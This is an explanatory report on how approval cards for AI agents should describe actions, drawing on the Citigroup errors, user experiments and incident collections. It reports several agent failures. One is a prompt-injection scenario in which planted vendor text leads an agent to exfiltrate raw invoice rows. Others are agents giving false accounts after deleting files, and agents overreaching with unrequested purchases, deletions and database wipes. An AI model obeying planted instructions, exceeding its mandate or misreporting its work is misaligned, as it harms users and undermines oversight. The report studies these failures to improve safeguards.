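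Citigroup's trading algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day. Further controls suspended most of the orders, but the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The error cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million for failures in its controls.

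The algorithm sent the orders to the exchanges gradually, which probably limited the loss more than either window did. Had it sent everything at once, cancelling after 14 minutes would have achieved little. A payment tool can give similar protection by holding an approved payment for an hour, as long as somebody checks it during that time. At Citigroup, the colleagues who were meant to watch orders as they ran were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on.

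The trader filled in the wrong field, hastily overrode the warning and gave the final OK. But the bank had shown its traders so many warning windows that they had learned to expect them to be harmless. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit had reported three months earlier that nobody checked whether overrides in PTE were appropriate.

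### Would better wording have prevented the errors?

A warning that stated the amount would probably have helped with the Revlon payment. The employee who clicked YES expected $7.8 million to leave the bank, so a warning that more than $900 million was about to leave would have contradicted what he believed. He might have assumed that the figure was wrong, as the manager did the next day when he blamed the software, but he would still have had a reason to stop and ask before the money left the bank.

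The trading error is evidence against the same claim. The final window correctly showed an amount more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked OK. The FCA does not explain why. The trader may have thought the size had already been checked, clicked through the second window out of habit after overriding the first, or missed the figure in the table.

Staff discovered both errors when a number differed from the one they expected, which suggests what the warnings lacked. The Citibank employee compared expected payments with actual ones. The trader opened a risk screen at 09:07 to check a junior colleague's work, expecting the desk to have about $1.1 billion riding on a rise in share prices. The screen instead showed $800 million riding on a fall, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader, who had just approved $196 billion, realised at once that something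 was wrong.

A card can encourage this comparison by placing the amount next to something the reader already knows. The order system had no record that the trader meant $58 million, but it did have the desk's warning level of $100 million, and could have shown that this order was almost 2,000 times as large. For Norvik, the software could show the payment beside the invoice total or the last payment to the same firm. The next section describes an experiment with 80 reviewers, which is useful because an incident cannot show how many other people would have noticed the error.

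### The two warnings rewritten

The sentences in the right-hand column are reconstructions that Citigroup did not display and nobody has tested on its staff. The Revlon total includes both principal and interest, and the trading total covers only the orders that had passed the hard blocks.

| Case | What the employee saw | Reconstructed effect statement |
|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment, 2020 | "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank" | Send $901.7 million to 315 lenders outside Citibank: $7.8 million interest and $893.9 million principal. |
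| Share sale, 2022 | 711 messages, with no total for the basket | Sell $196 billion of shares on stock exchanges in 13 European countries. |

If the staff had entered both transactions correctly, the first statement would have mentioned only $7.8 million of interest and the second $58 million of shares. Designers can therefore test any effect statement by writing it once for the action the user wants and once for a likely error. If the two versions are the same, the statement cannot reveal that error. "Money will leave your account" fails this test for Norvik because it fits both a payment of €1,840.00 and one of €184,000.

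If the warning had described the Revlon payment using the employee's note about the wash account, instead of the instruction itself, it would have been clear but false. When the software cannot calculate a total, it should hold the action until it can.

Replacing 711 lines with one sentence leaves out details that somebody may need. A trader might want to know which shares exceeded which limit, and an employee paying 40 suppliers will want to see each payment. The card can list these details below the total, with the largest or most unusual items first.

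### Limits that nobody at the screen can override

The regulators put more weight on missing limits than on wording. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, which was set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident, and the PRA called it the primary preventive control for errors of this kind. A hard limit on order size relative to a share's normal trading volume would also have stopped every order, but the bank applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

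Both regulators also criticised the warning window. The FCA called it poorly designed and wrote that good pop-ups give traders a chance to pause and review an order. The regulators thus regarded confirmation as useful, but thought it should not have been the main protection against an order of this size.

Hard limits can also fail if they are set too loosely. Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London eleven days after the error, but an order of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader wanted to sell, would still pass. PTE already blocked any order above $2 billion for a single share, a limit the bank cut to $250 million after the error. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved beyond a set threshold. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the error.

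A limit is hard only if the people it restricts cannot change it. The PRA found that traders using a different Citigroup system had made about 985 changes to its maximum trade size without the required approval, 31 of them increases. A limit can also fail unnoticed. A software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders in January 2021, and the bank found out in May, after its system had sent an exchange more than a million orders in about half an hour.

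For the Norvik payment, the company could limit any payment the agent prepares to €5,000. If the agent misread the decimal point and tried to pay €184,000, the software would refuse the payment without showing a card. An employee who needed to make a larger payment would do so outside the agent's tools, or ask a colleague to raise the limit for that one invoice. The agent must have no tool that can change the limit.

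A limit on the amount would not catch a payment of exactly €1,840.00 to a fraudster's account. The company could allow the agent to pay only account numbers that somebody has already verified, but a person would still need to check the details of a new supplier, or of an existing one with a new bank. An overpayment of €400 is also well below any practical limit, so the employee has to notice it on the card.

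## An experiment with 80 reviewers: what the card should say

Citigroup's stop-sign warning did not state the amount of the Revlon payment, and nobody can know how many employees would have refused the payment if it had. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar question about AI agents by showing 80 people requests on four different cards and counting how many wrong requests each group approved.

### A permitted file with forbidden contents

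One of their scenarios resembles the Norvik job. An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a note from a vendor in which somebody has planted instructions for it. Language models do not reliably separate text they should only read from instructions they should follow, so the agent follows the planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

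Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To refuse, the user has to remember asking for totals only and know that the file contains individual rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. They call a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the request alone, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

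The Norvik card has to help reviewers catch both a wrong account number, which would be visible in the payment request, and other suppliers' bank details in the attachment, which the request would not show.

### The four cards

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each card. Each person practised on two requests and then decided on 12, six of them proper and six that violated the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and the agent had taken up to 12 steps. A session lasted about 20 minutes.

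The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. The exact-action prompt added the values in the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log added the user's original instructions and a complete list of the agent's steps in order.

Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth card themselves and named it the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It contained the same facts as the log. The user's exact instructions were at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact pending transfer. Just above the buttons, a short statement connected the history to the transfer. In the invoice scenario, it began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then explained that the agent would send this file to the approved auditor. The card highlighted the two steps behind the statement, which the reviewer could open. It never labeled a request as a violation,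 so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instructions.

### What people approved

| Card | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact-action prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
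| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Each approval rate covers 120 decisions. The workload figure comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Higher scores mean the task felt more demanding.

People with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the wrong requests, while those with the ledger approved just under a quarter. That is still a lot if the requests are for irrecoverable payments. The ledger group's confidence also matched their results better. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. The score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.250.

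The better cards took more effort. Decisions took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and people approved 103 of the 120 proper requests instead of 110. The drop in approvals is small enough to be chance. If it is real, it would matter more in an office than in the experiment, where half the requests were wrong. If 10 requests in 1,000 were wrong and the same rates applied, people using the ledger would refuse about three more wrong requests and about 58 more proper ones than with the conventional prompt. That may be worthwhile for payments, since three wrong payments of €1,840 would lose €5,520 and the agent can ask again after a mistaken refusal. It would not be worthwhile for minor file edits.

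Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The rate was 22.5 points lower with the chronological log than with the conventional prompt. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% range of about 10 to 35 points for this difference. The real range is wider, because one careless person can approve six wrong requests, but it probably still excludes zero.

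The evidence for showing exact values alone is weaker, although adding them is the easiest improvement a designer can make. People with the exact-action prompt approved 14 fewer wrong requests out of 120 than those with the conventional prompt, and the same rough calculation puts the reduction between slightly below zero and 24 percentage points. About two-thirds of the wrong requests were cumulative violations, where the file name and recipient are accurate and the reviewer has no reason to object to them. Exact values may well help more when the values themselves are wrong, as they were at Citigroup, but the experiment had too few such cases to confirm this.

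### The same facts in a different order

Comparing the log with the ledger tests whether the arrangement of facts affects how well people review. The log contains every fact in the ledger, so extra information can't explain better results with the ledger. The comparison doesn't isolate arrangement perfectly, because somebody has to choose which two of a dozen steps to highlight, and that choice directs the reviewer's attention.

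People approved 39 of 120 wrong requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow, the order of the requests, and differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher.

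This interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the new arrangement prevents unsafe approvals. Most of the interval is on the favourable side, however, so it doesn't show that the arrangement is useless either. If the probabilities follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, then under the model the ledger has about a 90% chance of being better than the log. That is a reasonable basis for trying the design, though not for claiming that it works.

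The sample was too small to settle the question. Hossain and colleagues had 120 wrong requests per card. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 450 per card to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. In practice it would need more, because a reviewer who skims one request is likely to skim the others too.

The researchers also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their planned analysis before collecting the data. They measured approvals, comprehension, time, workload and confidence, including in several subgroups. With so many comparisons, one or two can look convincing by chance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. For example, people decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but the interval for that saving, 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, barely excludes zero. The estimate also applies only to the scenarios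 they used.

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these wrong requests with either card. Thirty decisions are too few to prove that the ledger fails here, but the result makes sense. If an agent copies bank details into a note, summarises the note in a spreadsheet and exports the spreadsheet as the attachment, one sentence about the last step leaves out the bank details. For such cases, Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step account.

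### Four principles for the text

Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four principles: quote the user's restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and link every claim to evidence. The experiment tested all four together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

When the card quotes the restriction, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on a faded memory of what they asked for. Quoting a restriction was easier in the experiment than it will be at work, because every scenario included a stated policy. In the Norvik example, the employee said only to pay the invoice and let the firm know. A card can quote that instruction, but it doesn't forbid anything. A company can add standing rules, such as "Never send one supplier's bank details to another", and the card can quote the rule that applies.

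To show the exact action, the card has to give the tool, file and recipient that the software has recorded. If any of these changes after the review, the software has to check again, just as the Norvik payment needs a new card if its amount or account number changes.

The combined consequence is the most distinctive of the four principles and the hardest to word. "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" sounds damning, but it would also be true of an attachment containing only totals, since totals are calculated from those rows. The sentence therefore fails the test applied to the Citigroup warnings, because it reads the same for a proper attachment and a forbidden one. "The attachment contains 312 individual invoice rows" would pass, but to print that, the software has to inspect the file as well as record where it came from.

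The card should link to evidence because its statement can be wrong. Reviewers in the experiment saw only correct statements, so how often people would catch a false one is unknown. Hossain and colleagues name this as a necessary next study. They tested their monitoring software separately on 120 violations, of which it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When they withheld some of the records it relied on, it detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. A confident sentence based on an incomplete record could mislead people more than a bare log, which doesn't single out any part as important. Until someone tests how often people catch false statements, the card should state any gap plainly, for example "The source of 2 pages could not be determined."

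The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested two small language models as agents against 120 attacks each. For one model, blocking reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6, and the number of proper tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. These figures are not directly comparable with the decisions of the 80 reviewers, but they support the lesson the regulators drew at Citigroup, that software should refuse requests it can determine break a rule and leave people the cases it cannot decide.

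### Where the words should come from

A card that an agent writes about its own action may be fluent but wrong, because the agent may have misunderstood the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness without showing any harm. Among the harm and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the damage in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent said "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

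People rarely post about an agent that described its work correctly, so these percentages don't measure how often agents' summaries are wrong in general. They also cover descriptions given after an action, while a card needs one before it. But an agent that cannot recognise what it has just done is an unreliable source on what it is about to do. An attacker who has planted instructions in something the agent read may also influence its summary.

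The recorded tool call does not have this weakness, because it is what the software will run. The Model Context Protocol (2024, 2025) recommends that an application show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. This is only a recommendation, and a developer can follow it by displaying a block of code that few office workers would understand.

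One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected shows why the raw call is not enough. An agent tried to delete a file named "~", which on many systems is also shorthand for the user's home directory. Because the agent did not mark the character as part of a file name, the command deleted the home directory instead. A card in the agent's words would have described the action as deleting one oddly named file, which the agent believed but which was wrong. A card with the raw command would have been accurate, but only readers who know the shorthand would have understood it. The software should have worked out which folder the command would affect and shown its full name and the number of files inside.

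This translation is simple for a payment, because the software fills a fixed sentence with the recorded amount, payee and account number. An attachment takes more work, because the call may identify it only by an internal code that the software has to look up. A browser agent's actions are harder still to translate, because the recorded action may be a click on a button whose meaning depends on the page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design that derives the card from the web action about to run, then checks that the browser performs the action the user approved.

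Even recorded values can contain text written by outsiders. A fraudster could put "Norvik (verified account)" in the payee field of an invoice, and the agent would copy it into the call. The card should take the supplier's name from the company's own records where possible and put quotation marks around any outside text. The agent's reasons for an action can still be useful if the card labels them as the agent's explanation and keeps them separate from the effect statement.

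### What people see today

Zhong and colleagues concluded that user approval was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups. An AI agent assigned most of the initial labels and the researchers reviewed them, so the counts involve some judgement. We also can't tell from them whether a clearer prompt would have changed anybody's answer.

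The uninformative prompts displayed a command instead of its effect. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file for the result. A short, routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as obscure, because it doesn't show the instructions inside the script, which can do anything the user's account allows.

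YoloFS, software by Zhong and colleagues, avoids the need to predict how an action will affect files. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area and shows the user which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed before they become final. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. No bank offers a comparable trial run for a payment, but a payment has only a few values that matter, so the software can describe it accurately beforehand, which it often cannot do for a script.

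*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask for approval while the agent works. The least informative prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context. Manus, a general-purpose agent, shows this kind of prompt by default, as does ChatGPT when it acts through outside services. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command by default. Google's Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when the agent requests wider permissions. For changes to files, Claude Code shows the old and new text together, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode gives a summary that the user can expand.

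Wang and colleagues point out that users see the most information when approving file edits and whole plans, but most prompts are for single commands and show the least. Their claim that raw commands suit technical users and few others is plausible, though they did not test it on anyone. They relied on documentation, so they may also have missed details that appear only on screen. Michael and Roesner tried the products themselves and found that even the name of a setting could mislead. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action on its own, such as creating an email draft.

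### The Norvik card in words

The following statements apply these ideas to the two Norvik requests. The account numbers and dates are invented, and nobody has tested the wording. The last column shows what the same template would print if something had gone wrong.

| Request | Vague version | Effect statement | The same statement for a likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Allow the assistant to complete this payment?" | Pay Norvik €1,840.00 for invoice 2071, to the account ending 6634. You last paid this account on 3 June. | Pay Norvik €1,840.00 for invoice 2071, to the account ending 9150. You have never paid this account. |
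| Email | "Send message with 1 attachment?" | Email Norvik's accounts department about the payment of invoice 2071. Attached: notice-2071.pdf, 1 page, with Norvik's bank details only. | Email Norvik's accounts department about the payment of invoice 2071. Attached: notice-2071.pdf, 4 pages, with bank details of Norvik and 14 other suppliers. |

The vague versions would read the same in both cases, and so would a warning that the payment cannot be undone. Such a warning may make the employee more careful, but it doesn't help them identify which account is wrong.

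Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so the digits alone would not help much. The sentence about the last payment tells employees whether the account is the same one used before. The software takes this information from the bank's records rather than the invoice, which a fraudster could have written. If the account is new, the card should show the full number so the employee can check it with Norvik.

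The software should check the words "for invoice 2071" separately. They are the agent's claim about the purpose of the payment, and the bank will transfer the money whatever invoice the agent names. The software can look up the invoice, confirm that it is unpaid and compare the amounts. If the invoice is for €1,440.00, the card should show "€400.00 more than the invoice", because an employee who glances at €1,840.00 may not notice a wrong digit.

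The email statement depends on software that can find bank details in a document. A program can usually find account numbers in ordinary text because they have a regular format, but it may miss them in a scanned image. If the program cannot read a page, the card should show this and omit the word "only". The complete message, the recipient's full address and a preview of the attachment should appear below the statement, because the employee cannot tell from a summary whether the email is polite or promises Norvik something the company never agreed to.

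An employee who reads that an account is new still doesn't know whether Norvik has really changed banks. The employee can find out by calling the firm at a number from an older record instead of the one on the invoice.

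## An experiment with everyday users: payments, messages and deletions they had not requested

Some of an agent's proposals are harder to judge than an account number, which is either right or wrong. While paying invoice 2071, the assistant might offer to set up a monthly paper order with Norvik that nobody requested but the company might want. Yan, who built the program that holds an agent's tool calls for the user, tested how people respond to such extras. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day. Some of its actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

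### Eighteen actions in one day

The participants lived in the United States and received $10 for a session that averaged about 11 minutes. Everyone followed the same script, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach.

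Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. In the second, a language model had checked each action against the task beforehand. Eight actions then ran automatically, and the 44 people in that group decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.

The other 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

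The cards had the same wording in all three groups. They described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and offered the buttons "Allow" and "Deny". They did not show whether the action was part of the task.

### What people approved when asked about everything

The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The table compares their approvals with those of the people who had written rules and then saw a card because their rule was "Ask me first".

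| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
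| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The phone call cost the user nothing, and hardly anyone objected to it. Including it raised the share of overreach approved from 32% to 40% among people who were asked about every action. Even without it, about one person in three approved an unrequested purchase, a permanent deletion or a look through their bank account. The public post had the fewest approvals, though a difference of five people out of 34 could be chance.

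The card for deleting the timesheet included the word "permanently", yet as many people approved the deletion as approved the travel insurance. Yan did not test the same card without that word, so the result doesn't show whether it affected approvals.

### Why writing rules did not help

Although the group with standing rules had thought about limits in advance, 114 of its 140 rules (81.4%) were "Ask me first", which postponed the decision. Only 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". Even for private information, where "Never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, 23 of the 35 people chose to be asked. This was reasonable, since they could not know what would come up that day.

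Surprisingly, people in this group approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw on cards, or 66.8%. Another 15 ran automatically under their rules. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to decide on everything, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 32 points.

The two approval rates are not directly comparable, because people who chose "Never" for a category saw no cards in it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every overreach action decided by a rule is counted as refused, the group with rules approved 54% of all its overreach, compared with 40% for the people asked about everything.

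Yan could not determine the cause. People who had written rules may have felt that the important limits were already in place, or they may have taken each card as proof that the assistant was behaving properly. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company would not have noticed the difference by surveying its users.

How well an "ask" rule works depends on how well people answer its prompts. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose the rule, some examples of the actions that will trigger a prompt.

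### Limits of the study

The participants risked no real money or files. They may have been less careful because the money was imaginary, or more careful because they had been told to act as if they were supervising a new assistant. One short session also cannot show how people would treat such requests after months of use. Yan worked alone, wrote the script and decided which actions counted as overreach, but the study was preregistered and others can check the records.

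Yan also recruited unevenly, assigning the first participants at random and later adding people to the standing-rules group only. Without the late recruits, that group had 16 members, and its rate of blocking overreach was 25 percentage points lower than that of the people asked about every action, so the late recruits did not produce the result. But 16 is oddly few, since an even split of the original 94 people would have put about 31 in each group. If the extra step of writing rules made some people give up, those who finished may have been more agreeable than average. This problem does not affect the figures for the 34 people asked about every action.

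### Not requested and not wanted

A person who approves travel insurance may want it, so the approval isn't necessarily a mistake. If they do want it, the card worked as intended, because the assistant suggested the insurance and the person considered it and agreed. The 40% approval rate is therefore not unsafe in the same sense as the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, where every wrong request broke an explicit instruction.

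Yan distinguishes what the task authorised from what the person preferred. To gather some evidence about preferences, Yan asked participants eight questions about similar actions before the simulated day. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach cards concerned something the person had earlier said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a specific action and a small price, while others may have pressed "Allow" without much thought.

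At the end, participants reviewed a list of the actions that had run, marking each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These answers would be the best available count of approvals people regretted, but Yan's paper does not report them.

Agents also do unrequested things outside experiments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents, many of them involving chatbots, into 12 types of failure. The most common type, with 261 cases, was a system going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Such collections contain complaints and leave out unrequested actions that users welcomed, so the count cannot show how often overreach is unwelcome.

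Conversely, some actions seem to fit the request, but the user would not want them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent told to clean up a folder of five files. The agent removes the rubbish but also deletes `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Users rarely list what an agent must leave alone, so it has to guess. A card reading "Delete .env.old" would look like part of the job and would probably not carry a label for unrequested actions.

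### Should the card mention that nobody asked?

The idea has some support among people who use agents at work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

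Software would have to work out what the request covered, which is difficult. Somebody who asks for a ride to the airport has also agreed to pay for it, even without mentioning money. The language model in Yan's second design sent participants all seven overreach actions, but also three required ones, including the ride. Its task was to select actions that needed a person's decision, not to write labels, but if the selected actions had been labelled "You did not ask for this", the label would have been false on three of the ten cards.

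The same group's results suggest how people might respond. They had been told that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so every card they saw was already a mild warning. They approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who were asked about everything. An explicit sentence on the card might work better than a general warning, but Yan did not test one, and Hossain and colleagues did not test quoting the user's instructions on its own.

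For now, it is safest to quote the request word for word and show any extra action on its own card. The card can say "Not part of your request" where a simple rule can establish this, for example when the employee named one invoice and the agent proposes a second payment. For the paper order, which the employee can still approve, the card could read: "You asked: 'Pay Norvik's invoice 2071 and let them know.' This is a separate purchase of paper for €45.00 a month."

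The opposite label, "You asked for this", is best avoided because the software could attach it to the payment even if the account number came from a fraudster, and the employee would then have less reason to check.

### What a recovery label can do

Even when people want an action, they need to know how bad a mistake would be. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if recovery is difficult or impossible. In their survey, 69.2% of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee said they relied on backups and version history to make mistakes recoverable.

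The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on software practitioners' descriptions of their habits, and the researchers did not show anyone such a label. No known experiment isolates the effect of a recovery label on an agent's confirmation card. A useful test would show the same requests with and without the label and measure how often people approve proper requests and wrong ones, because a line about permanence might make people refuse proper payments too.

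An accurate recovery label can help the employee decide whether a two-minute phone call is worth making before they approve, although it cannot show which account is wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi argue that an undo command alone does not show that an action is recoverable, and that every claim of recovery should state its conditions. Few people would read a full list on a card, but they need to know who can reverse the action, how, and until when.

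### Refunds, recalls and backups

A refund is a second payment, which the recipient has to make. If the company has paid Norvik twice, a refund may take one phone call and a few days, but a fraudster will not send one. Whether the company can recover the money therefore depends on who owns the account, which the employee is trying to establish when the card appears. A label such as "Refundable" would assume that the account belongs to Norvik.

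The payer's bank may help, but the company should not promise this on the card unless it has confirmed the terms with the bank. Some purchases come with a right to cancel, and for those the card can show the seller's deadline and any fee.

After the "undo send" delay ends, the sender can only write again. *Task-State Governance* treats a cancellation message as a remedy for a mistaken notification, which is fair if the first message gave the wrong meeting time. A cancellation would not help if the attachment to the Norvik email contained the bank details of 14 other suppliers. Deleting a public post doesn't make its readers forget it either. The important fact on a message's card is when the sender can no longer stop it.

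Deletions vary most, and early reports about them are often wrong. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov said that Claude Cowork deleted about 15 years of family photographs while tidying his wife's desktop. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent used terminal commands, so the files bypassed the Trash folder and ordinary recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped him restore them through iCloud. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records his account as an allegation. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover deleted files for 30 days unless they have permanently removed them. If Davidov's account is right, a card would have been wrong to promise recovery from the Trash, and also wrong to state that the photographs could never be restored.

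A service provider can also be wrong about whether a deletion is permanent. A coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover anything. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

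Researchers can also overstate permanence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that Summer Yue's agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, although the agent's message described them as trashed or archived. But in another case they collected, Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's temporary files and deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed.

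The software should therefore base the label for a deletion on the settings of the service that stores the file, and check them just before it shows the card. After the Replit incident, a spokesperson told IT Brew that the company had made its agent search the documentation for answers about recovery. That is better than letting the agent guess, but documentation only describes the normal case. A particular backup may be old, incomplete or, as at PocketOS, part of what the agent is about to delete. If the software cannot check the backup, the card can show "We could not confirm that a backup exists", and the software should treat the deletion as irreversible.

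People have less reason to check a request if the card wrongly labels the action as recoverable. If a deletion is wrongly labelled permanent, they may give up on files that a support team could still restore.

### The recovery lines for Norvik

The lines below would appear under the effect statements on the Norvik cards. They assume the mail service holds outgoing messages for 20 seconds and that the agent later proposes to delete a draft from the company's shared drive. The dates are invented, and the wording is untested.

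| Request | Misleading line | Recovery line |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Refundable" | Once the bank accepts this payment, you cannot reverse it yourself. You would have to ask the holder of the account ending 6634 to return the money. |
| Email | "You can undo this" | This email leaves 20 seconds after the bank accepts the payment. You can cancel it until then. Afterwards you cannot take back the message or its attachment. |
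| Deletion of a draft | "This cannot be undone" | This deletes the draft from the shared drive. Your IT department can restore last night's copy until 6 November. |

The payment line refers to the account holder because the account may not belong to Norvik. "Ask Norvik for a refund" would be good advice after an overpayment but useless after a fraud, and the software does not distinguish between the two.

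The 20 seconds for cancelling the email start when the bank accepts the payment, because the email is held until then. If the employee approves both requests at 9:05 and the bank accepts the payment at 9:12, the employee can cancel the email until 20 seconds after 9:12. The wording "20 seconds after you approve" would put the deadline seven minutes too early.

The deletion line mentions last night's copy because that copy does not include this morning's changes. An employee who has worked on the draft since then can see from the card that approving the deletion would lose that work.

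## European law: button labels, preselected options and fixed payment details

The button label may be the last thing an employee reads before paying Norvik. European consumer law regulates that text for online shops, and other European rules cover pre-ticked boxes and payments whose details change after approval. Hardly any of these rules bind the company in the Norvik example, but they are useful to a card's designer because legislators and courts have had to work out what a person agrees to by clicking.

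### The button that has to mention payment

Article 8(2) of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, applies when a consumer places an online order with a trader that requires payment. Directly before the order, the trader must clearly and prominently show what the consumer is buying, the total price, the length of the contract and any minimum period. The button's label must be easy to read and contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If it does not comply, the contract or order does not bind the consumer, who does not have to prove that the label misled anyone.

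Instead of the official phrase, traders usually prefer a shorter label such as "pay now" (Lewis Silkin, *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers when buying*, 2024). Eva, a legal adviser at the European Consumer Centre Netherlands, gives "Buy now" as another clear label (*Court of Justice*, 2022).

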